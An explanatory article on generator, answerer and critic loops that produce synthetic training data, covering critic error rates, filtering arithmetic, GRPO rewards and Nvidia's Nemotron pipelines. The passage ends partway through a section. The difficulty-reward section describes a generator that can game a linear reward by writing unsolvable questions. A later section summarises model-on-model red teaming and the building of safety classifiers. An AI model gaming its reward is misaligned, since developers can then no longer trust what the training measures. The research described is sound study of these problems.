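# Generator, answerer and critic models: how three-role loops make training data and improve language models

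## The three roles and the two ways of using them

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers improve one by training it further on examples of good work, or by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards those that scored well. Both methods need questions, answers and judgments, and people used to supply most of them. In a three-role system, language models supply them instead. A generator writes questions or tasks, an answerer responds to them, and a critic scores, accepts or comments on the result. Developers then use the critic's judgments either to select examples for a training set or directly as the training signal.

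Papers use different names for the three roles. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, call them proposer, solver and verifier. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use challenger, solver and judge, and Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, use questioner, responder and verifier. "Generator" is the name most likely to mislead, because many papers use it for the model that writes the answers. The generator in Chojecki's *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) produces outputs for a fixed battery of tasks, and *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports how often its "generator" solves a problem on the first try. From here on, "generator" always means the model that writes the questions, and "answerer" means the model that solves them.

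### One question, from writing to training

Suppose a generator is instructed to write a short word problem, and it writes one about how long a tank holding 240 litres takes to empty if a drain removes 8 litres a minute and a tap adds 3 litres a minute. The correct answer is 48 minutes. This generator worked only from its instruction, but others work from a source. In SPELL, by Yang and colleagues, the generator reads documents and writes a question and a reference answer.

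The answerer then tries the question several times. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the attempts differ. Suppose six of eight attempts give 48 minutes, and the other two leave out the tap and give 30. The solve rate, the share of sampled answers that count as correct, should be 75%.

Whether the result is 75% depends on how the answers are checked. On a verifiable task, a program or an answer key can check them by comparing numbers or running code against tests. An unverifiable task, such as writing a eulogy, has no single correct answer, so a critic model's score has to replace that check. The tank problem falls between the two. It has a definite answer, but the question is new, so there is no answer key. A critic that judges an answer without a known correct one is doing reference-free judging. If the system instead treats the answer that most attempts agree on as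 correct, that answer is a pseudo-label.

Let the critic accept all six correct answers and also one of the two wrong ones, because it too overlooked the tap. Its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that it accepts, is then 100%; *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the older statistical name, sensitivity. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is 50%. The acceptance rate over all eight answers is seven in eight, or 87.5%, against a true accuracy of 75%. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives the general relation:

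acceptance rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The two kinds of error can cancel in this sum. If a critic has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 60%, and the answerer is right 75% of the time, the acceptance rate is 60% + 15% = 75%. This equals the answerer's accuracy, yet one in five accepted answers is wrong. A single agreement figure is therefore a poor measure of a critic, and both rates are needed. Real critics differ in which error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites one scoring model that accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. The review finds, however, that model-based critics more often err towards accepting.

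The accepted answers can become training data in several ways. The simplest is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The answerer learns to reproduce the seven accepted answers, including the one that says 30 minutes. Another way is to build a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. Training then makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this.

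Reinforcement learning skips the fixed set of examples. The model produces outputs, each output receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, judges each answer against the others sampled for the same prompt. It computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

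Each accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer gets 0. With a perfect critic, the six correct answers to the tank problem would each have an advantage of about +0.58, and the two wrong ones would each have −1.73. With the critic above, the seven accepted answers each have +0.38 and the rejected one has −2.65. Training therefore mildly reinforces the wrong answer that the critic accepted, as much as it reinforces each correct answer, when it should strongly discourage it. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the answerer learns nothing from the question. A generator is therefore useful only while it writes questions that the answerer sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

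### A single pass or a loop

In a single-pass pipeline, a developer runs this process once, saves the accepted questions and answers as a dataset, and trains a model on it. Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, built an early one for reading comprehension. It used three separate models and, unusually, chose the answer before writing the question. The first model picked a phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph as the answer, and the second wrote a question to fit it. The third answered the question using the paragraph, and the system discarded the pair if its answer didn't match the original phrase.

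A question-answering model trained on about 19.9 million of these pairs matched the reference answer exactly on 88.4% of the development questions in SQuAD1.1, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The same model trained on the 87,599 human-written questions scored 87.7%. The three models in the pipeline were also trained on those human-written questions, so the pipeline multiplied human labels more than two hundredfold but still depended on them.

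In a loop, the improved answerer answers the next batch, which a retrained generator may write and a retrained critic may judge. Each such cycle is one round. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a continuing process, "not a one-off refinement". They allow outside models to take part as teachers or critics, provided the process runs without people once it has started. In a single pass, the wrong answer about the tank sits in a file, where someone can find and delete it before training, whereas in a loop the model that learned from it helps to produce the next round's data.

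The number of models used to fill the roles is a separate choice. SPELL uses one model, with different prompts for writing, answering and judging, and training signals from all three roles update the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Chu and colleagues start the generator and the answerer as copies of one base model and then train them separately, while their critic comes from a different model family. Sharing weights lets practice in one role help the others, but anything the model misunderstands about taps and tanks also affects all three roles.

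### Why developers want fewer human labels

Expert labour is expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for lawyers to teach and grade models. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions, which OpenAI used to improve its models. Each question took about two hours, so one answer cost roughly $200. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, which supplies such workers, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. By comparison, eight more attempts at a generated question take a little computing time.

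Saving money is only part of the motive, because people judge some tasks poorly however much they are paid. Yang and colleagues cite LongBench-V2, a test of reasoning over long documents, where human accuracy on the longest multiple-choice items falls to 25.1%, close to guessing. Labels from people at that level would be mostly noise. Many researchers expect this problem to spread as models catch up with the people who grade them, and this expectation explains much of the interest in loops, as opposed to cheap datasets.

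### From board games to three-role loops

The idea of a program that supplies its own practice is older than language models. Programs for Go and chess became very strong by playing against copies of themselves, which worked because the rules of the game determine the winner. Chojecki describes the rules of Go as a verifier without noise, which open-ended tasks lack. For language tasks, researchers instead used AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgments that humans made in earlier methods, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022.

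In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model they were training grade its own responses. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each response three times, out of five, against written criteria. The researchers averaged the grades and paired the highest-graded and lowest-graded responses to each prompt as a preference pair. DPO training on 3,964 pairs produced the next model, which repeated the process to make 6,942 pairs for training its successor.

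With GPT-4 as referee, the second model beat the first in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%, and the third beat the second in 47.7% and lost 12.5%. The model's grades also moved closer to human rankings, so in this experiment the critic improved along with the answerer. The result calls for caution because the win rates are a language model's preferences and the gains did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded from the lack of gains in those areas that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. They also expected the effect to level off.

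Yuan and colleagues trained the model to grade only during the initial fine-tuning, and the later DPO rounds trained it on responses alone. This was a weakness because a model soon stops learning from a critic that doesn't improve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the follow-up, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own gradings and learns from the results. Yuan and colleagues had also kept the generator fixed, but systems from 2025 trained it too. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes R-Zero, which writes mathematics questions and rewards its generator when the answerer is uncertain, and Absolute Zero, which writes programming tasks and checks them by running code. SPELL and *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then trained one model in all three roles, and in 2026 J-Zero added a separate critic that learns alongside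 the generator and the answerer.

### Where new information could come from

Reducing people's role in the process creates a difficulty that Chu and colleagues raise about their own design. If every signal comes from one model, it is unclear what that model could learn that it did not already contain.

The objection has a mathematical form, the data-processing inequality. Write P for the model's parameters at the start of a round, Q for the data that the model generates, and X for the capability it is trying to acquire. Let I(A; B) stand for mutual information, the amount that knowing A tells one about B. The data depend only on the model and on random noise that has nothing to do with X, so

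I(Q; X) ≤ I(P; X)

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) concludes that a closed loop can preserve or lose its information about X but never add any. The theorem is not in dispute, but there are two kinds of reply about how much it rules out in practice.

One is to break the assumption by bringing in information from outside the model, such as a document that the generator reads, a program that runs, or an answer key. The inequality then no longer limits what a round can add. A stronger critic also brings in outside information, though Liu and colleagues would call training a weak model on a stronger model's questions and verdicts distillation, not self-improvement.

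The other reply is that the inequality holds but does not rule out progress. A model may have knowledge that it cannot reliably produce, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls the "hidden knowledge" hypothesis. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical of self-improvement in general, but grants that further computation can bring out consequences already implicit in fixed data. In the tank problem, if each attempt is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, the majority among nine attempts is right about 95% of the time. Training on the majority answer makes the model answer correctly more often without giving it new information. But if the model is right in only 40% of its independent attempts at a question and makes the same mistake in the rest, the majority of nine is right only about 27% of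 the time, and training on it makes the model worse.

Liu and colleagues add that writing and checking a task is often much easier than solving it. A model can multiply two large primes, ask for the factors of the product, and check any reply with a single multiplication, but finding those factors may take it a very long time. The same model can therefore supervise work that it could not reliably do at the first attempt. They accept that this creates no new information in the strict sense, and they recommend that loops also draw on outside sources, because a fixed stock of information eventually runs out.

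Only experiments can show how far this advantage extends beyond tasks whose answers are easy to check. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 4B, guided only by the model's own verdicts. The model gained about 10% on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where logic determines who is lying. After training on open-ended prompts, it gained 1.6% on one mathematics test and 2.9% on another. An unreliable critic would explain the smaller gains, but the prompts and tests also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to the critic.

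## Building a dataset in a single pass

A single-pass pipeline may start from a document, a list of topics or a set of existing questions. After the questions are answered, a critic or a program checks the question-answer pairs. The developer keeps the pairs that pass and either discards the others or has a model repair them. Errors from an early stage carry into later ones, so it helps to know which stage introduces the most errors. Puri and colleagues tested this on their reading-comprehension pipeline by replacing one stage at a time.

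### Where an early pipeline lost accuracy

The pipeline's three models choose an answer, write a question to fit it and check the pair. To test it, the researchers split SQuAD's human-written training questions in half by document. They trained the three models on one half and had them write new questions about the documents in the other. Then they trained a question-answering model on the new questions and measured how often its answers exactly matched the reference answers in SQuAD's development set. For comparison, training on the 42,472 human-written questions about the same documents gave 86.3%.

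With human-chosen answers and machine-written questions, the score was 83.4%, which was 2.9 points lower than with human-written questions. When a model also chose the answers, the score fell another 4.3 points to 79.1%, even though the pipeline wrote 229,297 questions, over five times as many.

Choosing answers is hard because a paragraph contains many phrases and people would ask about only some of them. The simplest method, picking out names of people, places and organisations, scored 59.3%, since names make up only about half of SQuAD's answers. A model that chose the beginning and end of each phrase separately reached 77.2% but kept proposing near-duplicates, and one that chose both ends together reached the 79.1% above. Puri and colleagues add that the model has to find several good phrases in each passage, which is harder than finding one. Question writing was easier to improve, because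 larger models did it better. With human-chosen answers, increasing the question-writing model from 117 million to 8.3 billion parameters raised the score from 76.6% to 84.9%.

The check kept only the pairs on which the third model agreed with the first, which were 93,866 of the 229,297, or 41%. This recovered most of the drop from the earlier stages, raising the score from 79.1% to 86.3%, level with the human-written questions.

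Agreement between two models is a rough test, though. When the researchers applied it to questions with human-chosen answers, they discarded 43% of them, including many with good answers. The main question-answering model still improved slightly, from 83.4% to 84.0%, but an older and weaker one dropped from 79.0% to 76.5% because it needed the extra examples. To fix this, the researchers generated two questions for every answer and tested each separately. With machine-chosen answers, this kept 184,992 pairs and raised the main model's score to 87.1%, higher than with the human-written data.

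A larger checking model also helped. A checker with 345 million parameters kept 144,322 pairs and led to a score of 85.9%, while one with 1.2 billion led to 87.1%. Puri and colleagues suggest that the larger model can answer more of the questions and therefore passes more of the valid ones. No version of the check can catch a mistake that both models make.

### Starting from a document

Many generators now also act as answerers, writing the question and the answer together. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to keep a correct scientific answer when a user challenges it, and they needed science questions for the supervised part of the training. They gave passages from papers in chemistry, biology, Earth science and related fields to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which wrote a question, a final answer and a rationale for each passage. They prompted it to write questions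 as difficult as the source material, in the same domains as the test benchmarks but not identical to any item in them.

The critic, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, checked whether the question was well posed, whether the answer followed from the passage, whether the rationale supported the answer, and whether the answer options were ambiguous or inconsistent. The researchers discarded any candidate that failed a check. This critic has an easier job than the critic in the tank problem because it can compare the answer with the passage instead of solving the question from scratch. Because it comes from a different company than the generator, it is also less likely to share the generator's blind spots or to show preference leakage, which means favouring the generator's style.

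It is hard to tell how good the resulting data were. Xu and colleagues do not report how many candidates GPT-5.4 wrote or how many the critic accepted. Ordinary fine-tuning on science questions and answers barely improved their smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. Its average accuracy after criticism on three science benchmarks rose from 38.15% to 39.09%, while the full method raised it to 51.49%. Most of the full method's gain came from a reinforcement-learning reward for changing wrong answers and keeping right ones.

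Ready-made software now implements the same design. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for preparing training data. One example reads a PDF, writes question-answer pairs and scores how well the source passage supports each answer, with a threshold of 0.7. A fuller version adds a quality threshold and uses a separate, larger model as the judge to avoid "self-leniency". Developers still have to measure what a score of 0.7 means, because the same threshold can be stricter with one critic than with another.

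When the task is a piece of software, a program can do much of the checking. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) is unusual in giving a count for every stage. The researchers started with 1,200 generated tasks and allowed up to five attempts to produce working data for each, which left 1,119. They then allowed up to three attempts to build an environment to score solutions, which left 1,106. A final sanity check on the scores from these environments left 912, or 76% of the original tasks. This last check removed 194 of the 288 tasks that were lost, even though their code had already run successfully, because code that runs can still score solutions wrongly.

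### Nvidia's pipeline from 2024 to 2026

Nvidia, where Puri and most of his co-authors worked, has since described several much larger pipelines for its Nemotron models. The fullest account is the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). The generator was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral. To get variety, Nvidia had the generator list broad topics and then subtopics, and added some topics that people had collected, for a total of 3,000. The generator also worked from about 12,000 keywords for programming and about 17,000 for mathematics. Its first questions tended to be very short, so it rewrote them in more detail.

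The synthetic prompts still seem to have been easier than real ones. Nvidia had Mixtral answer both its synthetic prompts and prompts real users had typed into chatbots, and the answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average. Nvidia took this to mean that the real prompts were more difficult and complex, and it included both kinds in the training data.

The critic was a reward model, which is a language model adapted to output scores instead of text. It rated responses on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, and Nvidia dropped every dialogue that scored below a threshold. For preference pairs, Nvidia used an answer key or a program to pick the better response wherever one existed. Elsewhere it first had a general language model compare the two responses in both orders, and kept the pair only if the model chose the same response both times. This approach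 chose the better response in 54% of the hardest chat comparisons in RewardBench, a test of critics, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model was right in 87% of them, so Nvidia switched to it.

After filtering, Nvidia had about 800,000 coding examples, a general blend of 200,000 examples, and preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000. People had annotated only about 20,000 examples, half of which were used to train the critic and for preference training, so a few human judgments influenced a far larger dataset. The coding examples alone raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 57.3% to 70.7%.

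Nvidia trained an intermediate model on the first batch of data and then used that model to generate a second, better batch, which makes the whole project a short loop. It also moved to a stronger base model between the two batches, so both changes contributed to the better final model.

Later Nemotron reports describe more specialised checks. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers over 18 million training samples, Nvidia discarded malformed examples and repetitive reasoning. An internal audit had also found that some of the models supplying answers occasionally aligned with particular political entities or promoted nationalist narratives. Nvidia removed these answers by searching for phrases such as "our values", which works only when the slant shows in the wording. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia generated examples of turning plain-language requests into database queries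 and kept 96,500 after filtering. The report also describes tool-use conversations in which critics judged each turn and then the whole conversation.

Two of the newer reports measure the data's effect. Nvidia generated questions for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from the training portions of many public datasets, leaving out the test portions. Adding these questions to a test run of further training raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%. Accuracy on mathematics rose only from 87.6% to 87.9%, and the other gains Nvidia lists were all under two points. Nvidia calls the data "benchmark-oriented", and practice with the format of such tests may explain part of the gain on GPQA.

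The other result, in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), comes from a much smaller set of 9,949 program-verified examples of JSON, a standard format for structured data. Training that included them raised a Nemotron Nano model from 80.2% to 86.9% on one test of structured output and from 64.5% to 72.1% on another. This suggests that fewer than 10,000 examples can improve a model substantially when the skill is narrow and the check is close to perfect.

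### The arithmetic of filtering

Most checks are far from perfect, and the share of correct answers in the data they keep depends heavily on the share in the original batch. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It judges two batches of 10,000 answers, an easier one in which 60% are correct and a harder one in which 20% are.

| | Easier batch | Harder batch |
|---|---|---|
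| Correct answers before filtering | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers before filtering | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Correct answers kept | 5,400 | 1,800 |
| Wrong answers kept | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Total kept | 6,600 | 4,200 |
| Share of kept answers that are correct | 82% | 43% |

In general:

share correct after filtering = accuracy × true-positive rate ÷ acceptance rate

After filtering by the same critic, the easier batch is mostly correct, but the harder one is still mostly wrong. Filtering multiplies the odds, meaning the number of correct answers for every wrong one, by the critic's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate, a ratio of 3 here. The odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 in the easier batch and from 0.25 to 0.75 in the harder one. For the harder batch to end up 90% correct, or 9 to 1, the ratio would have to be 36. With the true-positive rate still at 90%, the false-positive rate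 would have to fall from 30% to 2.5%.

A strict critic can therefore be useful even if it rejects many correct answers. The scoring model mentioned earlier, which accepts 2.0% of wrong answers and rejects 39.2% of correct ones, would keep only 1,376 answers from the harder batch, but 88% of them would be correct. This trade-off is worthwhile if generating more answers takes little compute, as it usually does.

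A second critic with the same error rates would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first critic's. Keeping only the answers that both critics accept would leave 2,340 from the harder batch, 69% of them correct. A second critic that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would not change which answers are kept.

Real datasets mix easy and hard questions, and an average can hide the difference in accuracy between them. If the two batches above form one dataset, 67% of its answers are correct after filtering. But the harder questions, where the model has the most to learn, supply 2,400 of the 3,600 wrong answers and only a quarter of the correct ones.

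The evidence is mixed on how much the remaining errors harm the trained model. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) trained critics that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers compared 9,000 examples whose final verdicts they had verified with 9,000 that they had not filtered for correctness, and found no loss of performance from skipping the filter. They used unfiltered data in their main experiments to save computing time. In the pipeline of Puri and colleagues, by contrast, filtering added 7.2 points. One likely reason for the difference is that their check rejected 59% of the pairs, many of which had badly chosen answers. Filtering helps less when most of the data are already sound, or when a flawed example still teaches a useful way of reasoning.

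### Errors that survive and rare cases that do not

Measuring what gets past a check requires knowing the truth about each example. In *CasualSynth* (the title misspells CausalSynth, the method's name), Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this by choosing the facts before generating the text. A statistical model of cause and effect draws a consistent set of facts about, say, a patient in intensive care. A language model then writes a clinical note that has to express those facts, and a checker extracts the facts from the note and compares them with the originals. On one health dataset, notes from the full system matched the specified facts 99% of the time, compared with 45% without the checker.

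For free text, the checker includes a model that scores how strongly a passage supports a statement, and the developer sets the score needed to pass. The researchers tried five thresholds and compared the checker's verdicts with human judgments:

| Threshold | Valid notes accepted | Accepted notes with an error that a human found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.80 | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| 0.85 | 96.3% | 1.8% |
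| 0.90 | 90.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 78.2% | 0.8% |

No setting removed every error. Above 0.85, each further reduction in errors meant rejecting many valid notes, and the dataset's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.3% at the strictest setting. Cheng and colleagues attribute this drop to the language model having to redo notes that were already right, which sometimes made them worse. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The human comparison covered 500 samples, so one percentage point is about five notes. The checker's separately reported precision also implies somewhat different error rates, nearly 13% at the loosest setting and 0.2% at the strictest.

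These results are good, but the case is favourable because the checker can compare each note with what it is supposed to contain. A critic judging an answer to a new question usually has no such reference.

Discarding failures also skews the dataset in a way the error rate doesn't show. Language models fail more often on some facts than others, especially combinations that contradict the usual patterns in their training data. If the specification calls for a wealthy person who spends little, the model may write about one who spends freely. On first attempts, Llama-3.1-70B produced an acceptable text for 82% of typical combinations but only 18% of unusual ones. Suppose a developer specifies 900 typical cases and 100 unusual ones and discards every failure. About 738 typical and 18 unusual cases survive, so the unusual share falls from 10% of the dataset to 2.4%. The dataset would then misrepresent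 how common unusual cases are in the world, even if every remaining example were accurate.

### Repairing instead of discarding

Cheng and colleagues kept the facts and had the model try again. After a failure, the checker identifies which fact the model got wrong and prompts it for a new version, up to ten times. This raised the 70-billion-parameter model's success rate on unusual combinations from 18% to 88%. In the example above, unusual cases would then make up 9% of the final set. The success rate of a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, rose from 5% to 58%. The system also logs whatever still fails, so users of the dataset can see which cases are missing.

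Repair works best with a strict critic, because each new attempt gives the critic another chance to accept a bad example. If a model keeps getting a case wrong and the critic accepts 30% of wrong attempts, independently each time, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten is 97%. If the critic accepts only 2% of wrong attempts, the chance is 18%. The risk is lower if the model repeats the same mistake and the critic consistently rejects it, but a developer who adds retries should measure the errors in the final set again.

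Some pipelines correct an answer while the model is still working on it. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B work through tasks that required several tools, such as a search engine and a program interpreter. GPT-4o marked each step as correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones, and Llama continued from the corrected version. This keeps an early mistake from derailing later steps, and each correction also produces a preference pair made up of the incorrect step and its replacement.

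GPT-4o was an imperfect critic, but its labels were still useful. When Nath and colleagues tested models on choosing between a faulty step and a human correction, two versions of GPT-4o scored 71% and 73%, counting ties as half. The researchers trained one reward model on judgments of individual steps and another on judgments of whole attempts, then used each to pick the best of 30 attempts by the original Llama model. The step-trained model picked a correct attempt 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the other. Nath and colleagues suspect that going beyond the critic's own ability would require human data.

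Nvidia combined repair with limited human review in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). A language model translated English documents into twelve priority languages, mostly Indian ones. Nvidia kept a translation if it passed a quality check, either at first or after a rewrite. People read samples of the output and used what they found to improve the prompts and checks. A sample is also enough to estimate a critic's error rates, which the arithmetic above depends on.

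### Safety data

Developers also need examples of harmful requests and good responses to them, and the same stages can produce both. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot replied, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. These are the usual three roles, but here the developer wants the answerer's failures because they show what needs fixing and can serve as examples of what to avoid.

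Because failures are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag more harmless replies than offensive ones. Suppose 300 of 10,000 replies are offensive, and the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 270 offensive replies and 485 harmless ones, so almost two-thirds of the flagged set is harmless. Training a model to avoid every flagged reply would teach it to avoid many good ones. For the same reason, a raw count of flagged replies is a poor measure of how dangerous a chatbot is.

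Later in 2022, Perez and colleagues applied the method more widely in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Language models wrote and filtered 154 datasets that test for behaviours such as telling users what they want to hear, and human reviewers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. Other researchers later trained the attacking model and its target against each other over many rounds.

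In the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a written principle, and revised it. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices became the training signal for harmlessness. People still wrote the principles and judged helpfulness. Because the same model wrote and criticised the answers in the first stage, a harm it did not recognise would remain after revision.

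Two later methods keep the written principles but use them differently. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had a model reason about requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt. A second model, also given the rules, scored the results. The researchers then trained on the high-scoring ones with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the trained model had to recall them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write both acceptable and forbidden examples from a list of rules, then trained separate classifiers on these examples to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The acceptable examples matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them a classifier can score well by blocking everything.

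What a developer should filter out of a dataset depends on its purpose. For Nemotron-4, Nvidia removed potentially unsafe user prompts from the fine-tuning data, which trains a model to imitate the responses it sees. It kept such prompts in the preference data, because a model can learn to tell safe responses from unsafe ones only from prompts that could lead to either.

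## Training the generator to write useful questions

In a loop, developers can train the generator as well as the answerer, whereas a single-pass pipeline doesn't update the generator when its questions fail checks. The generator writes a batch of questions, and the current answerer tries each one several times. The results determine each question's reward, and reinforcement learning, usually GRPO, makes the generator more likely to write the kinds of question that earned high rewards. This training doesn't require examples of good questions, so what the generator learns to write depends mostly on what the reward measures.

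Rewards usually cover format, solvability, difficulty and variety. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to use software tools, such as a flight-booking service. Its generator writes a user's request, a menu of available tools, and the correct call to one of them. A program gives one point for including all the required parts, one for a readable menu and one for a readable call. It adds 0.4 if the call uses a tool on the menu, 0.4 if it fills in every required field, and 0.2 if the values in those fields appear in the request. A generator loses the 0.2 if, for example, the call includes a travel date that the user never mentioned. The program can't tell whether the call is a sensible response to the request, so the current answerer also acts as a critic and rates that from 1 to 5.

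### How hard a question should be

The difficulty part of the reward depends on the solve rate, p. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, set out the formulas that several systems use. Absolute Zero uses a linear reward and R-Zero a peaked one, while other systems use the variance of the answerer's results:

linear reward = 1 − p

peaked reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

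variance reward = p(1 − p)

| Solve rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Peaked | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |

The linear reward is highest for a question that the answerer never solves. The generator can easily write such questions by leaving out necessary information or supplying a wrong answer key. For example, it could ask how long a tank takes to empty without giving its volume, and get the full reward. Absolute Zero avoids this by setting the reward to zero when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the highest possible reward is then 0.875, for a question solved once, so the formula still favours questions that the answerer can barely solve.

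The peaked and variance rewards are highest at 50% because of how the answerer learns. In GRPO, a correct answer with a reward of 1 is 1 − p above the group's average, and a wrong one with a reward of 0 is p below it. If all the answers score alike, these differences vanish and the answerer learns nothing. The average squared difference is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance reward therefore measures how much contrast the answerer can learn from. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025), use these differences directly, so a 50% solve rate gives the strongest signal. Standard GRPO also divides them by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages equally large overall for any mixed group. A 50% target still helps there because it makes mixed groups more likely. If a question's true solve rate is 50%, eight independent attempts all get the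 same score less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% of the time at a solve rate of 25% and 66% at 5%.

SPICE turns the variance into a bell-shaped reward, which is 1 at a solve rate of 50%, about 0.82 at 25% or 75%, and about 0.04 at 0% or 100%. Liu, Jin and colleagues compared it with other rewards by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, separately with each reward and scoring each trained model on eleven mathematics and reasoning tests. The reported average was 40.7% with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with SPICE's. The first two averages look slightly too low. Weighting the reported mathematics and general scores by the number of tests reproduces SPICE's 44.9% but gives 41.9% for Absolute Zero's reward and 44.1% for R-Zero's. The order stays the same, but SPICE's advantage over R-Zero's reward shrinks to less than a point.

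None of these formulas can distinguish a hard question from one where the answerer is guessing. A meaningless multiple-choice question with four options has a solve rate of about 25%, so it receives half the maximum peaked reward and three-quarters of the maximum variance reward. Solvability checks are therefore necessary even when the difficulty reward is well designed.

The measured solve rate is also noisy. When it is measured over eight attempts, a question with a true solve rate of 50% earns an average peaked reward of only about 0.73, because the measured rate is often higher or lower. Acikgoz and colleagues allow for this by giving the full difficulty reward anywhere between 25% and 75%, a range that includes the measured rate for such a question 93% of the time. Outside that range the reward falls gradually, and it is zero if no attempt succeeds.

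Replacing the gradual fall with sharp cut-offs lowered the trained answerer's average accuracy by 3.74 percentage points, nearly as much as the 4.30 points lost by removing the difficulty reward. The generator also learns by GRPO, so if all its questions fall outside the range and score zero for difficulty, the difficulty reward can't favour the ones that came closest.

Even a question at the right difficulty may teach the wrong skill. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use tools for examining images. The generator's reward was the answerer's accuracy with the tools minus its accuracy without them. A question the answerer solves half the time either way would earn the full peaked reward, but it earns nothing here because the tools don't help. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.7% on seven tests, compared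 with 42.2% using R-Zero's reward. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.0%, compared with 51.4% using R-Zero's reward.

This margin reward is highest when the answerer always succeeds with tools and always fails without them. But the answerer trains only with tools, and it can't learn from a question it always gets right. Yang, Zhao and colleagues discard questions with a solve rate of 0 or 1 before training, so their filter removes the questions that earn the generator the highest reward.

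### A target that moves

The answerer's solve rate changes as it learns, which can undo the generator's training. Suppose the answerer solves 43% of the generator's questions, so the peaked reward trains the generator to write easier ones. Meanwhile, the answerer also trains, and its solve rate on the original questions rises to 55%. Those questions are now too easy, and the generator has learned to write even easier ones.

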